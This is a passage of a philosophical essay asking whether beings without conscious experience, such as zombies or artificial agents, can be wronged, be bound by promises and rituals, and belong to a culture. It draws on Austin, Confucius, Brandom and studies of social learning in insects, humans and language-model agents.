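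Rawls said that the potential to develop the powers is enough, which covers most children, but he put off the hardest cases. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention that critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum have found this inadequate. They reply only that difficult cases at the edge of the two powers at least make sense, because citizens need those powers to cooperate. This may explain why the woman can't serve in parliament, but not why she should have a weaker claim to protection.

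Kant's theory has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Kantians accept that people like her lack basic moral status. They say we should still treat her humanely for other people's sake, but that gives her only derivative standing and seems to miss the main reason not to hurt her, which is that it would cause her pain. Other Kantians argue that every human being necessarily has the relevant moral nature, even if it never shows. Christine Korsgaard argues that valuing anything commits us to valuing ourselves as ends, and therefore to valuing every human and animal as an end too.

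A simpler solution is to treat the two powers as sufficient for claims but not necessary. In his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls said only that they were sufficient for entitlement to equal justice, and the argument for artificial persons doesn't require more than that. The capacity to suffer could then be another basis for claims, so the woman would have claims because of what she can feel, and the zombie because of what it can understand and do. We would still have to decide whose claims come first when they conflict.

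### Agents who can wrong us but can't be wronged

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, also imagines artificial agents that are responsible for what they do but feel nothing. She argues that even if such an agent is as competent as a human, we sometimes have a reason to prefer that a human make a moral decision, because humans, unlike these agents, can be wronged and can feel emotions.

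*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) compares several jobs. A mechanic has to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because her cat is ill. The customer needs someone to weigh her request fairly, and it doesn't matter much whether the mechanic has feelings. A military commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks feelings do matter here, because soldiers and commanders need to trust one another and feel solidarity, and because the commander should feel the weight of the decision afterwards.

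A human commander who had gone numb after years of war would have some of the same shortcomings, so the objection applies to humans as well as artificial agents. Still, it suggests that experience can matter for who should fill a role, even if it doesn't matter for who can be blamed.

Semler's claim that these agents can't be wronged has much more drastic consequences. She says an artificial agent would have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of a human's rights, unless other human interests were at stake. On her view, we could destroy or reprogram it whenever it did wrong, and even punish it for things it hadn't done. Semler assumes for the sake of argument that moral status requires consciousness, and notes that some Kantians would deny that a moral agent could lack it. Her permissive view of punishment depends on this assumption, but her point about feelings doesn't.

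The disagreement matters if someone burns down a warehouse and the police arrest the zombie employer, knowing he is innocent but expecting his conviction to deter other arsonists. Semler's reasons apply to him as well as to machines, because they depend only on a lack of conscious experience. On her assumption, a false conviction might be wrong because it deceives the public, but it wouldn't wrong *him*. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument, he is a full member of society, and the conviction violates his rights. Their main reasons for rethinking the rights of artificial persons don't apply to him, since he has one body, grows old and can't copy himself.

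| | Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Semler |
|---|---|---|
| Would he be responsible if he had started the fire? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a false conviction wrong him? | Yes | No |
| Is he owed a share of public resources for his own sake? | Yes | No |
| Should he be allowed to serve on a jury? | Presumably, as an equal citizen | No |

Semler would keep him off juries because she thinks jurors should be the defendant's equals. For her, that includes being able to take part fully in blame and being subject to the same judgments. But if he is responsible for his actions, a court can try him too, so he is subject to the same judgments unless a punishment has to be felt.

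At his trial, the employer could explain exactly why the conviction was unfair. He would be right that he was innocent, that the court was breaking its own rules, and that it would be wrong to treat the machinist this way. Because Semler assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged, she has to say that his only mistake would be to add that the court was wronging him. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can say that he would be right about that too. Their argument shows that the court is breaking fair terms with someone who has kept them, but it doesn't show that ten years in prison would be bad for him.

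## Can promises and rituals bind people whatever they feel?

When the machinist asks for his pension, the zombie employer could also argue that a real promise requires feeling committed, and that he has never felt committed to anything, so he only said the words. If this defence works, no promise can bind a being without feelings.

The excuse that an oath was only words is at least as old as Greek tragedy. In Euripides's *Hippolytus*, from 428 BC, a nurse makes the young Hippolytus swear to keep a secret, then tells him that his stepmother, Phaedra, is in love with him. Horrified, he threatens to tell his father. When the nurse reminds him of his oath, he replies that his tongue swore it but his heart did not. The line became notorious. In a comedy by Aristophanes, a man gets the character Euripides to swear to rescue him, then reminds Euripides that it was his mind that swore, and not his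 tongue.

### Why an insincere promise is still a promise

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin quoted Hippolytus's line in lectures at Harvard in 1955. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) points out that we often use words to do things rather than to describe them. If you say "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" and somebody accepts, you have made a bet. Austin calls such utterances performative.

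Promises are so solemn that we may think they work differently, and that "I promise" merely reports an inner act of binding oneself. Austin notes that someone who says this sounds like a serious moralist. But he has given Hippolytus a way out, and he has also given the bigamist an excuse for his "I do" and the cheat a defence for his "I bet". Austin thinks that accuracy and morality are both on the side of the plain saying that "our word is our bond". (He is a little hard on Hippolytus, who never uses the excuse. Phaedra accuses him of rape in a letter, and his father believes her and curses him, but Hippolytus still keeps the secret. He is already mortally injured when the goddess Artemis tells his father the truth, and adds that piety stopped him from breaking his oath.)

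Austin lists six conditions that a performative has to meet. The examples in the table are mostly his.

| Condition | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People accept the procedure | A husband says "I divorce you" where nobody recognises divorce by announcement | No divorce |
| The right people use it in the right circumstances | An uninvited stranger smashes the bottle and names the ship | The ship still has no name |
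| They carry it out correctly | Someone bets on "the race" on a day with several races | No proper bet |
| They carry it out completely | Someone offers a bet and nobody takes it | No bet |
| They have the thoughts, feelings or intentions it is designed for | Someone promises to pay but doesn't intend to | An insincere promise |
| They act accordingly afterwards | Someone promises to pay and then doesn't | A broken promise |

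If one of the first four conditions fails, the person hasn't performed the act, which Austin calls a misfire. If one of the last two fails, the person has abused the procedure but has still performed the act. Ben, the pension committee member who thought the manager had no authority to make promises, was claiming that the company's promise had misfired. The zombie employer is claiming the same about his own promise, but he can show at most that he abused the procedure.

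Austin says he can hardly prove that an insincere promise still binds, but there is a good reason to agree with him. If a promise counted only when the speaker meant it, a swindler who never intended to pay you would have escaped an obligation by being dishonest. You could accuse him of deceiving you but not of breaking his word, although you could accuse an honest man of that if he meant to pay and later changed his mind. Some people may prefer to say that the swindler owes you the money because he led you to rely on him. But this also depends on what he said and what it made you expect, so his private reservations still don't help him.

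The zombie employer may not even have abused the procedure. Austin requires a person who promises to *intend* to keep the promise, and the employer did intend to, since he paid for three years before he wanted the boat. Unless intentions have to be felt, his promise was sincere. Condolences differ because they call for sympathy. Austin says that if you offer them without it, you have still offered them, but you had no business doing so. Madva doubted that Zed, the friend who said sorry during one of his spells as a zombie, had apologised at all. If we extend Austin's treatment of condolences to apologies, Zed did apologise, but his apology was hollow, which would explain why you might want to hear it again.

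### Fingarette's Confucius

Austin thought his conditions applied to any act with "the general character of ritual or ceremonial", whether or not it involved words. The American philosopher Herbert Fingarette took up this idea in a 1966 article, *Human Community as Holy Rite*, and a 1972 book, *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred*. His subject was the *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations that later followers compiled and attributed to Confucius.

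A central idea in the *Analects* is *li*, or ritual propriety, which covers sacrifices and funerals but also everyday manners. Fingarette thought *li* had a kind of magic power, which he illustrated with a handshake. You see an acquaintance in the street, smile and put out your hand, and he smiles and puts out his. You don't have to order him to do this or pull his arm up, and neither of you has to work out what to do, because you both know the ceremony.

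On Fingarette's reading, people become fully human by learning to take part in such ceremonies. He compared a person to a sacrificial vessel, which is holy because of its part in the rite, not because of anything inside it. He even claimed that Confucius had no idea of an inner mental life, writing that "the entire notion never entered his head" (quoted by Fingarette's critic Slingerland, 2013, in *Cognitive science and religious thought*).

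This is a claim about what Confucius thought, and Fingarette was not suggesting that people in ancient China had no experiences. A more moderate version doesn't need the historical claim. In *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, Chan (2026) argues that shared ritual practice can ground ethical agency, and that intention, choice and individuality have a place within that practice. So a defender of Fingarette can give both ritual and the mind a role in ethics.

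### Acting "as if"

The anthropologist Robert Weller and three co-authors from other fields argue more generally, in *Ritual and Its Consequences* (Seligman et al., 2008), that people performing a ritual behave *as if* the world were a certain way, while knowing that it often isn't. When you say "please" as you ask for the salt, you treat the other person as free to refuse. A parent who asks a child to please clear the table does the same, although the child isn't really free to refuse. Similarly, someone with a headache who says she is "fine" deceives nobody, because both people know what kind of exchange it is.

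Seligman and colleagues contrast ritual with sincerity, which requires our outward acts to match what we feel or believe. In ritual, they say, our inner states are "often irrelevant", because performing the act is enough to show that we accept the convention. People who distrust ritual have to keep proving that they mean what they say, which they write is a "never-ending production of new signs of sincerity" (quoted in First Things' *Sincerity or Ritual*).

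Two neighbours have disliked each other since a quarrel about a fence. When they meet at the gate, he says "Good morning, how are you?" and she says "Fine, thank you." Neither feels any warmth, and each knows that the other doesn't either. The greeting still changes what each may expect from the other. They are now on speaking terms, so if her pipe bursts that evening, she can knock on his door and ask for help. If he swears at her a minute later, she can complain that he was civil only a moment ago. If she had walked past without answering, she would have shown her feelings more accurately, but she would also have been rude to him.

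A funeral can change people's relations much more. Seligman and colleagues describe a practice that the anthropologist James Watson studied among rural Cantonese families in Hong Kong. These families trace descent through men. They believe that a child inherits bones from the father and flesh from the mother, and they associate bones with the family line and think flesh pollutes it. When a man dies, his daughters and daughters-in-law rub their hair against the coffin before it leaves the village, to take on the pollution of his decaying flesh. Once the flesh has gone, the family digs up the bones, cleans them, puts them in an urn and later reburies them in a tomb. The dead man is now an ancestor who can bring his descendants luck and children. A daughter-in-law who loathed him can still help make him an ancestor.

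In another of the book's examples, however, the members of a family love one another but spend their days shouting and grabbing each other's hairbrushes. The parents insist on "please" and "thank you", and life improves for a while. Seligman and colleagues say that the family needed better manners, not more love. That seems right, and the example shows that courtesy can do something love doesn't. But because these people already loved one another, the example doesn't show what courtesy would be worth in a family whose members had never felt anything for one another.

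### Mourning without grief

Parts of the *Analects* are hard to reconcile with the idea that feelings don't matter in ritual. In one saying (3.26), Confucius asks how he could bear to look at a man who performs rituals without reverence or mourns without grief.

A longer passage (17.21) concerns the custom of mourning a parent for three years. Confucius's student Zai Wo thinks one year is enough, because ritual and music will decay if a gentleman neglects them for three. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon after the death. Zai Wo says he would, so Confucius tells him to go ahead, and explains that a gentleman in mourning keeps to the custom because fine food and music give him no pleasure. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius calls him inhumane. He says parents carry a child in their arms for three years, and asks whether Zai Wo didn't receive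 three years of love from his parents.

A critic of Fingarette can naturally read Confucius as testing a ritual here by asking how Zai Wo feels, but Confucius's last remark, about the three years Zai Wo's parents spent caring for him, complicates this reading. They gave him that care whether or not he grieves for them. If that is why he owes them the mourning, his lack of grief is a second fault and doesn't release him from the duty. When Confucius told him to go ahead, he may have been rebuking him rather than giving permission.

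Slingerland also cites Confucius's complaint that he has never met anyone who could see his own faults and bring a lawsuit against himself inwardly, and his description of the "village worthy" as a thief of virtue. The village worthy follows every convention and impresses his neighbours, but has no inner commitment to living well. Slingerland argues that such worries about hypocrisy make no sense without some idea of an inner life. He finds the same idea in the *Book of Odes*, a collection of older poems that Confucius revered. In one, a wife whose husband has sent her away walks slowly down the road with a reluctant heart.

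Fingarette dismissed the few uses of the word for "inner" in the *Analects* as vague allusions. Slingerland replies that they fit a consistent picture of the self as a container, whose outside can mislead people about what is inside. He adds evidence from psychology that people everywhere attribute hidden thoughts and wishes to one another from early childhood, so it would be very surprising if the idea had never occurred to Confucius.

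Both sides can cite one passage about sacrifice (3.12). It says that Confucius sacrificed to his ancestors as if they were present, which Seligman and colleagues cite as an example of ritual's "as if". Confucius also says there that if he is not fully present himself, "it is as if I did not sacrifice at all". Fingarette accepted that a ceremony needs sincerity and personal "presence". Slingerland quotes P. J. Ivanhoe's objection that "presence" still refers to an inner self, even in quotation marks. In Austin's terms, the saying about grief describes an abuse, because the man does mourn, though badly, while the saying about sacrifice comes closer to describing a misfire.

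Slingerland seems to be right about Confucius, but the passages he cites show less about experience than expected. A man needs only access consciousness to examine his conduct, find a fault and resolve to correct it, because he is using information about himself. The village worthy's problem is that he lacks commitment, and he may still feel delighted with himself. A zombie could examine its conduct, and it could also be committed if commitment doesn't have to be felt. Grief is harder for a zombie to have, so the mourning passages are better evidence that Confucius wanted people to feel something.

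### From one unfelt act to a practice without feeling

Austin, and Seligman and colleagues, give good reasons to think that an act can bind a person who doesn't have the matching feeling at the time. But promises and rituals may still depend on some people having such feelings some of the time, just as a party can go on after any one guest leaves but not after they all do.

The same authors also give reasons to resist the conclusion. Austin describes procedures designed for people with certain thoughts or feelings, and an insincere condolence can pass for a real one only because condolences usually express sympathy. Seligman and colleagues say that people can't directly share their desires, fears or frustrations, and that ritual creates a common world in which they can feel for one another. They also quote the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, who thought that Confucian rites helped to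 hold society together by expressing certain feelings and so keeping them alive. Seligman and colleagues reject his emphasis on social harmony, but if he was right about feelings, an indifferent mourner is taking part in a rite that works because other mourners do feel something.

These points concern how human practices work, and perhaps why humans have them. They don't show that a practice without any feeling would be worthless. To test that, we need to consider a case in which no one feels anything.

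### The island of zombies

Imagine an island where everybody is a zombie and always has been. The islanders farm, trade and make promises. One spring, a farmer asks her neighbour for seed and promises to help him with his harvest in return. He gives her the seed and plants an extra field, because he is counting on her help. When the harvest comes, she goes fishing, and half his crop rots. He tells her that she gave her word. The other islanders agree with him and refuse to lend her anything until she makes up for it. Has she wronged him?

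Austin says that accepting a procedure involves more than generally using it, because no fact about what people usually do can establish what they ought to do. The islanders do more than follow a pattern of behaviour that looks like promising. They criticise those who break promises, accept excuses from those who were ill, and argue about whether a promise made under threat should count. A farmer who thought the rules unfair could refuse to follow them and explain why. If accepting a rule also requires feeling bound by it, the islanders accept no rules, but a human who keeps his promises out of unreflective habit has also stopped accepting the rule, which seems wrong.

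Suppose, then, that the farmer really did promise. Whether she wronged her neighbour depends on why breaking promises is wrong. If it is wrong because it harms people who rely on them, she wronged him only if losing his crop was bad for him. Hedonists will say it wasn't, and some desire theorists will say it was. The same problem arises if breaking promises is wrong because promising is useful. Promises help the islanders grow more food, but if nothing is good or bad for any of them, it is hard to see why more food would be better.

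Another explanation is that a promise gives somebody else authority over what you do. The farmer gave her neighbour the right to hold her to the harvest or let her off, and then acted as if the decision were still hers. On this view, she wronged him even if the loss did him no harm, just as you would wrong a friend by breaking a promise that turned out not to matter to him. This is the best argument that promises bind on the island. A sentientist can reply that only a being that matters for its own sake can have such authority. That may be true, but it is a claim about who can hold rights, and the fact that human promises usually involve feelings doesn't establish it.

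A variation on the story suggests that whether a promise binds two people doesn't depend on what others in the practice feel. Suppose the islanders were once conscious and lost their experience one at a time, with no change in anyone's behaviour. The farmer and her neighbour were among the first to lose theirs, and the last conscious islander was a hermit on the far shore whom neither had met. If a practice of promising needs only *some* participants with feelings, the farmer's promise stopped binding her when the hermit stopped feeling anything. This is hard to believe. Remote events can affect what we have, as when a banknote loses its value because strangers stop accepting it, but in that case the strangers' behaviour changes. If the farmer's duty requires feeling, the feeling more plausibly has to be her own or her neighbour's. We still have to ask whether a being without experience can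 owe something or be owed it, and the fact that the practice is shared doesn't help us answer.

Mourning loses more than promising does on the island. The islanders can bury a farmer's father, settle who inherits his fields and agree to leave her in peace for a season, which changes what they may expect of one another. But nobody at the graveside feels the grief that Confucius thought a mourner should have, and if comfort is something felt, nobody's visit comforts her. If Confucius asked the islanders whether they would be at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon after the death, they would say no and mourn for the full three years. He would have no reason to accuse them of the village worthy's kind of hypocrisy, since they would be as committed to the custom as any human mourner.

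## Does belonging to a culture require experience?

An anthropologist on the island of zombies would see the islanders mourn for three years and refuse seed to people who break promises. They presumably also cook and greet one another in ways they learned from their parents. Whether they have a culture depends partly on how she defines the word.

Biologists usually use "culture" to mean learned behaviour that lasts. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an animal culture as the sum of a population's traditions, which are behaviours that animals learn from one another and that persist in the population over time. In 1953, for example, a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to get the sand off. Within a decade, macaques were washing them in seawater between bites, perhaps for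 the taste. By the 1980s, some were stealing washed potatoes, and others dug pools in secluded places where the thieves wouldn't see them.

Many anthropologists and philosophers mean something richer by "culture". In *Consciousness, Culture, and Significance*, Durt quotes Edward Tylor's 1871 definition, which lists knowledge, belief, art, morals, law and custom. Durt also mentions later scholars who analyzed about 300 definitions. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote of "webs of significance", an idea close to that of a cultural order, with its shared norms and meanings.

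A group could have traditions without a cultural order. A group of macaques may wash potatoes for generations without any of them thinking there is a proper way to do it. So we need to ask separately whether a being must have experience to take part in a tradition and whether it must have experience to belong to a cultural order.

### Traditions among flies and bees

Danchin, Noebel and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural flies*, looked for traditions in fruit flies. In the basic experiment, a female watched through glass while another female chose between two males, one dusted with pink powder and one with green. When the observer later had a similar choice, she picked the same colour as the other female about 68% of the time.

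The researchers tested whether such copying could sustain a tradition by looking for five properties. Flies have to learn the preference from others, and the young have to be able to learn it from the old. They also have to remember it, apply it to a type of male rather than one individual, and conform to the majority. According to IAST, the research institute in Toulouse where one of the team worked, the flies met all five conditions. They copied females 11 days older than themselves, and after five spaced demonstrations they showed the preference 24 hours later. They chose males by colour even when the males also differed in some other way, such as having curly wings.

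Conformity matters because copying is unreliable. Suppose every female in a group prefers green, and each newcomer copies one female at random with a 68% chance of matching her. Then 68% of the newcomers will prefer green. If later newcomers copy the previous ones in the same way, the figure falls to about 56% and then to 52%, which is almost no preference. But if each newcomer has a 68% chance of matching the *majority*, the figure stays near 68% for as long as green keeps its majority. With six newcomers at a time, green will lose its majority nearly 30% of the time, but with a hundred it hardly ever will.

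Flies seemed to follow the majority, even when the majority was only three demonstrations to two. Danchin has presented simulations with 100 females in which no traditions emerged without conformity, but with it some lasted up to 20,000 steps. The team also ran chains with real flies, in which six observers became the demonstrators for the next six. IAST reports that preferences persisted for at least eight steps.

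Other biologists doubt these results. Thornquist and Crickmore (2019) argued that the data were suspiciously regular, with the 36 real chains matching the predictions more closely than almost any chains would by chance. They also pointed out that the powder stops males from courting until they have groomed enough of it off. If green powder came off faster one day, green males would do better in both the demonstration and the test, which would look like copying. The original team replied in *Response to comment on "cultural flies"* (Pocheville, Noebel and colleagues, 2019) that the criticism rested on mistaken analyses. But *Mate choice copying in Drosophila is probably less robust than previously suggested* then reported an attempt to reproduce the basic effect that found no unambiguous support for it, perhaps because of small differences in procedure. For now, it seems unsafe to rely on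 flies as an example of culture.

The bumblebee evidence is better, though it covers only part of the definition. Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar solution. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it.

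The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for 30 to 40 foraging sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for pushing the blue tab. All five had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned the task. The successful bees may have learned by following close behind their partners and so making the same movements.

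This shows that a bee can learn from another bee something it would be very unlikely to discover alone. The experiment didn't test whether the skill would persist in a colony. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with a simpler box, found that a demonstrator's technique spread through colonies, and that bees kept to it even after discovering the alternative. In the wild, however, a colony of these bees usually lasts only one generation, and the young queens that survive may have little chance to learn from experienced workers.

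Scientists disagree about whether insects are conscious, so none of these experiments is a clear case of culture without experience. But the researchers didn't have to settle that question, because whether a group has a tradition depends on how its members learn and how long the behaviour lasts. Thornquist and Crickmore criticised the fly study over its statistics, its powder and the effect of air pressure on learning, and they would have had no reason to add that flies might not feel anything.

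### Traditions with machines in them

Machines make better test cases than insects, at least for people who are confident that a particular machine feels nothing. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) put simple learning programs at the start of chains of human learners. The 1,155 human participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each link they followed. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people rarely find it because they tend to avoid such losses.

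There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time people took to practise on six. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew some of the five might be machines, but not which ones.

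Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, at least one person learned it from the machines, but it later died out. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of people also described the strategy in writing, which shows that many understood it rather than just repeating moves.

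The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) presents the result as the beginning of an age in which humans and machines share a single process of cultural evolution. If these small programs felt nothing, the experiment shows that something can start a tradition without feeling anything. But it doesn't show that a tradition can survive without experience, because everyone who kept this one going was human.

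In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 agents, with no human players, from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its last five pairings, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

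With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about round 15, and the fourth model took longer. Each round covers many pairings across the group. Agents usually repeated a letter that had worked and switched when it had failed. Once a group agreed on a letter, it normally kept to it indefinitely. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference for them at the start.

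If these agents felt nothing, then a tradition can exist without experience, because they learned the convention from one another and it persisted. The models got their abilities from human writing, so one could object that their conventions depend on human culture, but the agents' own interactions led different groups to adopt different letters as their conventions.

### What a regularity lacks

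In an imaginary village, people end the harvest supper with a song. Everybody stands for the last verse except those who have lost a relative since the previous harvest. One villager is a zombie, who moved there as a young man and learned the custom from his neighbours. One year he stays in his seat, and the woman beside him hisses at him to get up. He tells her that his brother died abroad in the spring, and she apologises. A few minutes later he notices a boy sitting because he is tired, and explains to the boy why he has to stand.

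A visitor could learn to predict who will stand and who will sit without understanding that anyone was doing anything right or wrong. For the villagers, the custom is a norm. The boy made a mistake, and the zombie could correct him. The woman also made a mistake when she corrected somebody who had done nothing wrong, and he could point this out. Even a majority could be mistaken. If most of the village forgot the custom one year and sat down, an old man could tell them they had got it wrong.

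Nothing like this happens in the naming game. If 23 agents say "M" and one says "Q", the agent that says "Q" and its partner both lose 50 points, and the rules don't count either name as wrong. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always gave a rival name. The whole group switched to that name once these agents made up a large enough share of it, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the name. The new name was then the convention, and nothing in the game made it a mistake to abandon the old one.

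Punishing people who depart from a pattern brings it closer to being a norm, but isn't enough to make it one. In *Conformity in mate choice*, Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) distinguish two reasons for following a majority. A tourist in South-east Asia might try durian, despite its unpleasant smell, because so many people eat it that it must be good. Other people conform because the group rewards those who do and punishes those who don't. Nöbel and colleagues note that some animals, particularly insects, also punish group members for breaking rules. But a punishment can be mistaken, as the woman's hiss was. If breaking a norm just meant doing something the group punishes, she couldn't have been wrong to hiss at him. A dog could learn to stay on its feet during the last verse if people shouted whenever it lay down, but it couldn't tell them if they had shouted at it by mistake.

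So a member of a cultural order must be able to take correction, dispute it and correct others. The question is whether any of this requires experience.

### The parrot and the observer

The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives an account of norms on which belonging to a culture doesn't seem to require experience. He compares a parrot that reliably says "red" in response to red things with a person who observes that something is red. If the person says that a cloth is red, she is committed to its being coloured, she can't also say that it is green all over, and somebody can ask her how she knows. None of this follows when the parrot says "red". Brandom (2018) says that a claim gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, where it can both serve as a reason and need one.

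Brandom calls this ability "sapience" and contrasts it with "sentience", his word for the awareness we share with many animals that lack language, not specifically the capacity to feel good or bad. He is partly explaining the views of an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars. According to Brandom, it makes no essential cognitive difference for Sellars's purposes whether the thing that merely responds to red is a sentient organism or an artefact. The parrot may experience red vividly, but this does not help it know what "red" means.

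The zombie who stays in his seat is in effect claiming that he has lost a relative. His neighbours may offer him sympathy and ask who died. They can accuse him of lying if they find out that he made it up because his knees hurt. He knows this, and he keeps track of what other people commit themselves to by sitting or standing. On Brandom's account, he seems to be a full participant, whereas a parrot that has picked up the tune is not, even if it loves singing.

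It doesn't follow that sapience could exist without sentience. A contributor to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* argues that, on Brandom's view, a being can observe things in the full sense only if it can already respond to them in many ways that sentient creatures do. This may be true, but the zombie tells red from green and turns towards a loud noise just as his neighbours do, so the argument counts against him only if those responses have to be felt.

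Another doubt concerns commitment. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) points out that when people tell us they have understood, we take this not only as a sign of something going on inside them but also as a commitment we can hold them to. The author thinks it very doubtful that there can ever be commitment without human involvement. This is a reasonable worry about a computer program, since it is often unclear who will answer for what the program tells us. It is less of a worry about the zombie, because he lives next door and his neighbours can hold him to account when they find out that his brother is alive.

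### Does a member have to care?

Someone could play Brandom's game very well without caring how it turned out. According to a book description from Penguin, the American philosopher John Haugeland argued that "giving a damn" is essential for having a mind. Applied to norms, this means a participant has to care about getting things right.

A norm survives only if some people insist on it when it would be easier not to. Suppose half the village forgets to stand for the last verse, and everyone who notices shrugs and sits down too. If people always responded this way, the villagers would soon have no standard for what they should do beyond what they happen to do.

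Insisting is more than being stubborn. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, some agents always gave the rival name, but only because the researchers had fixed their answers. The old man who tells the villagers to stand wants to get the custom right, so he would change his mind if someone showed him that he had mixed up the verses.

But does caring require feeling anything? Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. Lecture notes from Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explain that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could enlarge or diminish them. The zombie has an elaborate picture of himself, and he would defend his reputation if someone called him a liar. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguishes his criticism of early language programs from the philosopher John Searle's.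 Haugeland pointed out that these programs had failed and tried to explain why, while Searle argued that they would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully. A zombie never fails where a human would succeed, so only an objection like Searle's could apply to him.

Care might still involve having something to lose. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), which extends the tradition Haugeland worked in, describes commitment as staking oneself on a project or a relationship without any guarantee. If the villagers stopped speaking to the zombie, he would lose their help and company, and he would work hard to win them back. Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about whether this loss would be bad *for him*. So requiring care excludes the parrot and the naming agents fairly easily, but it excludes the zombie only if a stake has to be felt.

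### Winks, twitches and sore shoulders

Durt would probably say that Brandom has left out what makes the custom mean anything to the villagers. Durt starts from an example by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyes, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at an accomplice. The movements may look exactly the same. To describe the wink as a wink, we have to say that the boy is deliberately sending somebody a message, in a code they both understand, without letting the others know. Geertz argued that anthropologists need descriptions of this sort, which Ryle called "thick".

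Durt uses "significance" to mean what a thick description captures. He thinks people establish it together through shared ways of behaving, so it doesn't belong to any single person. But he also thinks that revealing the significance of things is an essential part of what consciousness does. Consciousness makes us aware of some of the significance established in our culture, and what we become aware of guides how we behave. He concludes that culture and consciousness are closely interdependent.

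He is using "consciousness" broadly here, and complains that many philosophers restrict the word to felt experience and so leave out understanding and thinking. As he points out, you can feel that you understand a French sentence without understanding it. So that feeling alone can't be the difference between understanding the sentence and failing to understand it. A defender of the zombie could say that the difference lies in what people can do with the sentence, such as answer it, translate it or act on it, and that access consciousness is enough for this.

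Durt would not accept that understanding can be separated so neatly from experience, because he thinks that understanding is a richer level of experience and not something added to it. This may well describe how human beings understand things, but it doesn't show that other ways of understanding are impossible. A zombie boy who winks is deliberately sending a message in a shared code, so he meets every condition in Ryle's description.

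Durt has a stronger case where culture shapes how things feel. He mentions *katakori*, a Japanese medical concept that roughly means neck and shoulder pain. Having the concept apparently makes Japanese people more prone to the condition than speakers of other languages. Cultures also differ in how close people can comfortably stand when they talk. A zombie who grew up in Japan would see a doctor about *katakori* and step back when a stranger came too near, but he wouldn't feel any ache or feel crowded. If a people's culture includes how life feels to them, he doesn't share that part of it.

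A person can belong to a culture without having all of these experiences. A woman who has been deaf from birth has never heard the harvest song, but she can know when to stand and what it means to stay seated. The zombie is a more extreme case because he shares none of his neighbours' experiences, and some of them may feel, when they find out, that nobody was there singing with them. They would be right that he doesn't feel what they feel, but they would still have to explain how he could correct the woman about the last verse.

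### Luhmann's society without minds

Unlike Durt, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that a society consists of communications, not of people or their thoughts. In his view, minds are part of a society's environment, much as the weather is part of a farm's.

Luhmann thought that a communication has three parts: somebody selects information, expresses it, and somebody else understands that the expression was meant to convey something. The next communication shows what was understood. When the zombie says that his brother died in the spring and the woman says she is sorry, she responds to his remark as an announcement of a death. She might be thinking about the washing-up, but that thought plays no part in the conversation unless she mentions it. Others can respond only to what someone says, because nobody can put a thought directly into a conversation.

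This explains how a custom can survive so much inattention. Half the singers may be bored on a given evening, but they still sing the song through to the last verse. It also seems to make the zombie's lack of experience irrelevant, since the other villagers' feelings aren't part of their society either.

But Luhmann's theory supports the zombie's membership less than it seems to. If society consists only of communications, then nobody is part of it, and the zombie is no more a member than the deaf woman or the old man. The villagers do address the zombie and take up its remarks, but whether they do so is a different question from whether it is a member. Luhmann also thought that communication depends on minds in its environment, because only they can perceive what people say and write. He took these minds to be conscious. A defender of the zombie could reply that it would hear the song and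 sing it back just as well, but that is not Luhmann's argument.

### Three ways of having a place at the supper

Much of the disagreement about who belongs to a culture comes from treating three roles as one. A *carrier* learns a practice from others and can pass it on. A *contributor* adds something that others take up. A *member* is answerable to the culture's norms, meaning it can get them wrong, take correction and correct others.

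The parrot at the inn is a carrier if other parrots, or children, learn the tune from it. A contributor need not even be an agent. If a printer's mistake changes a word in the song sheet, and the villagers like the new word and keep it, the mistake has contributed to their culture. Brinkmann and colleagues' programs did more than this, because they discovered a strategy that worked. They were contributors but not carriers, since they had learned the strategy through their own practice and not from other players.

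| | Carrier | Contributor | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
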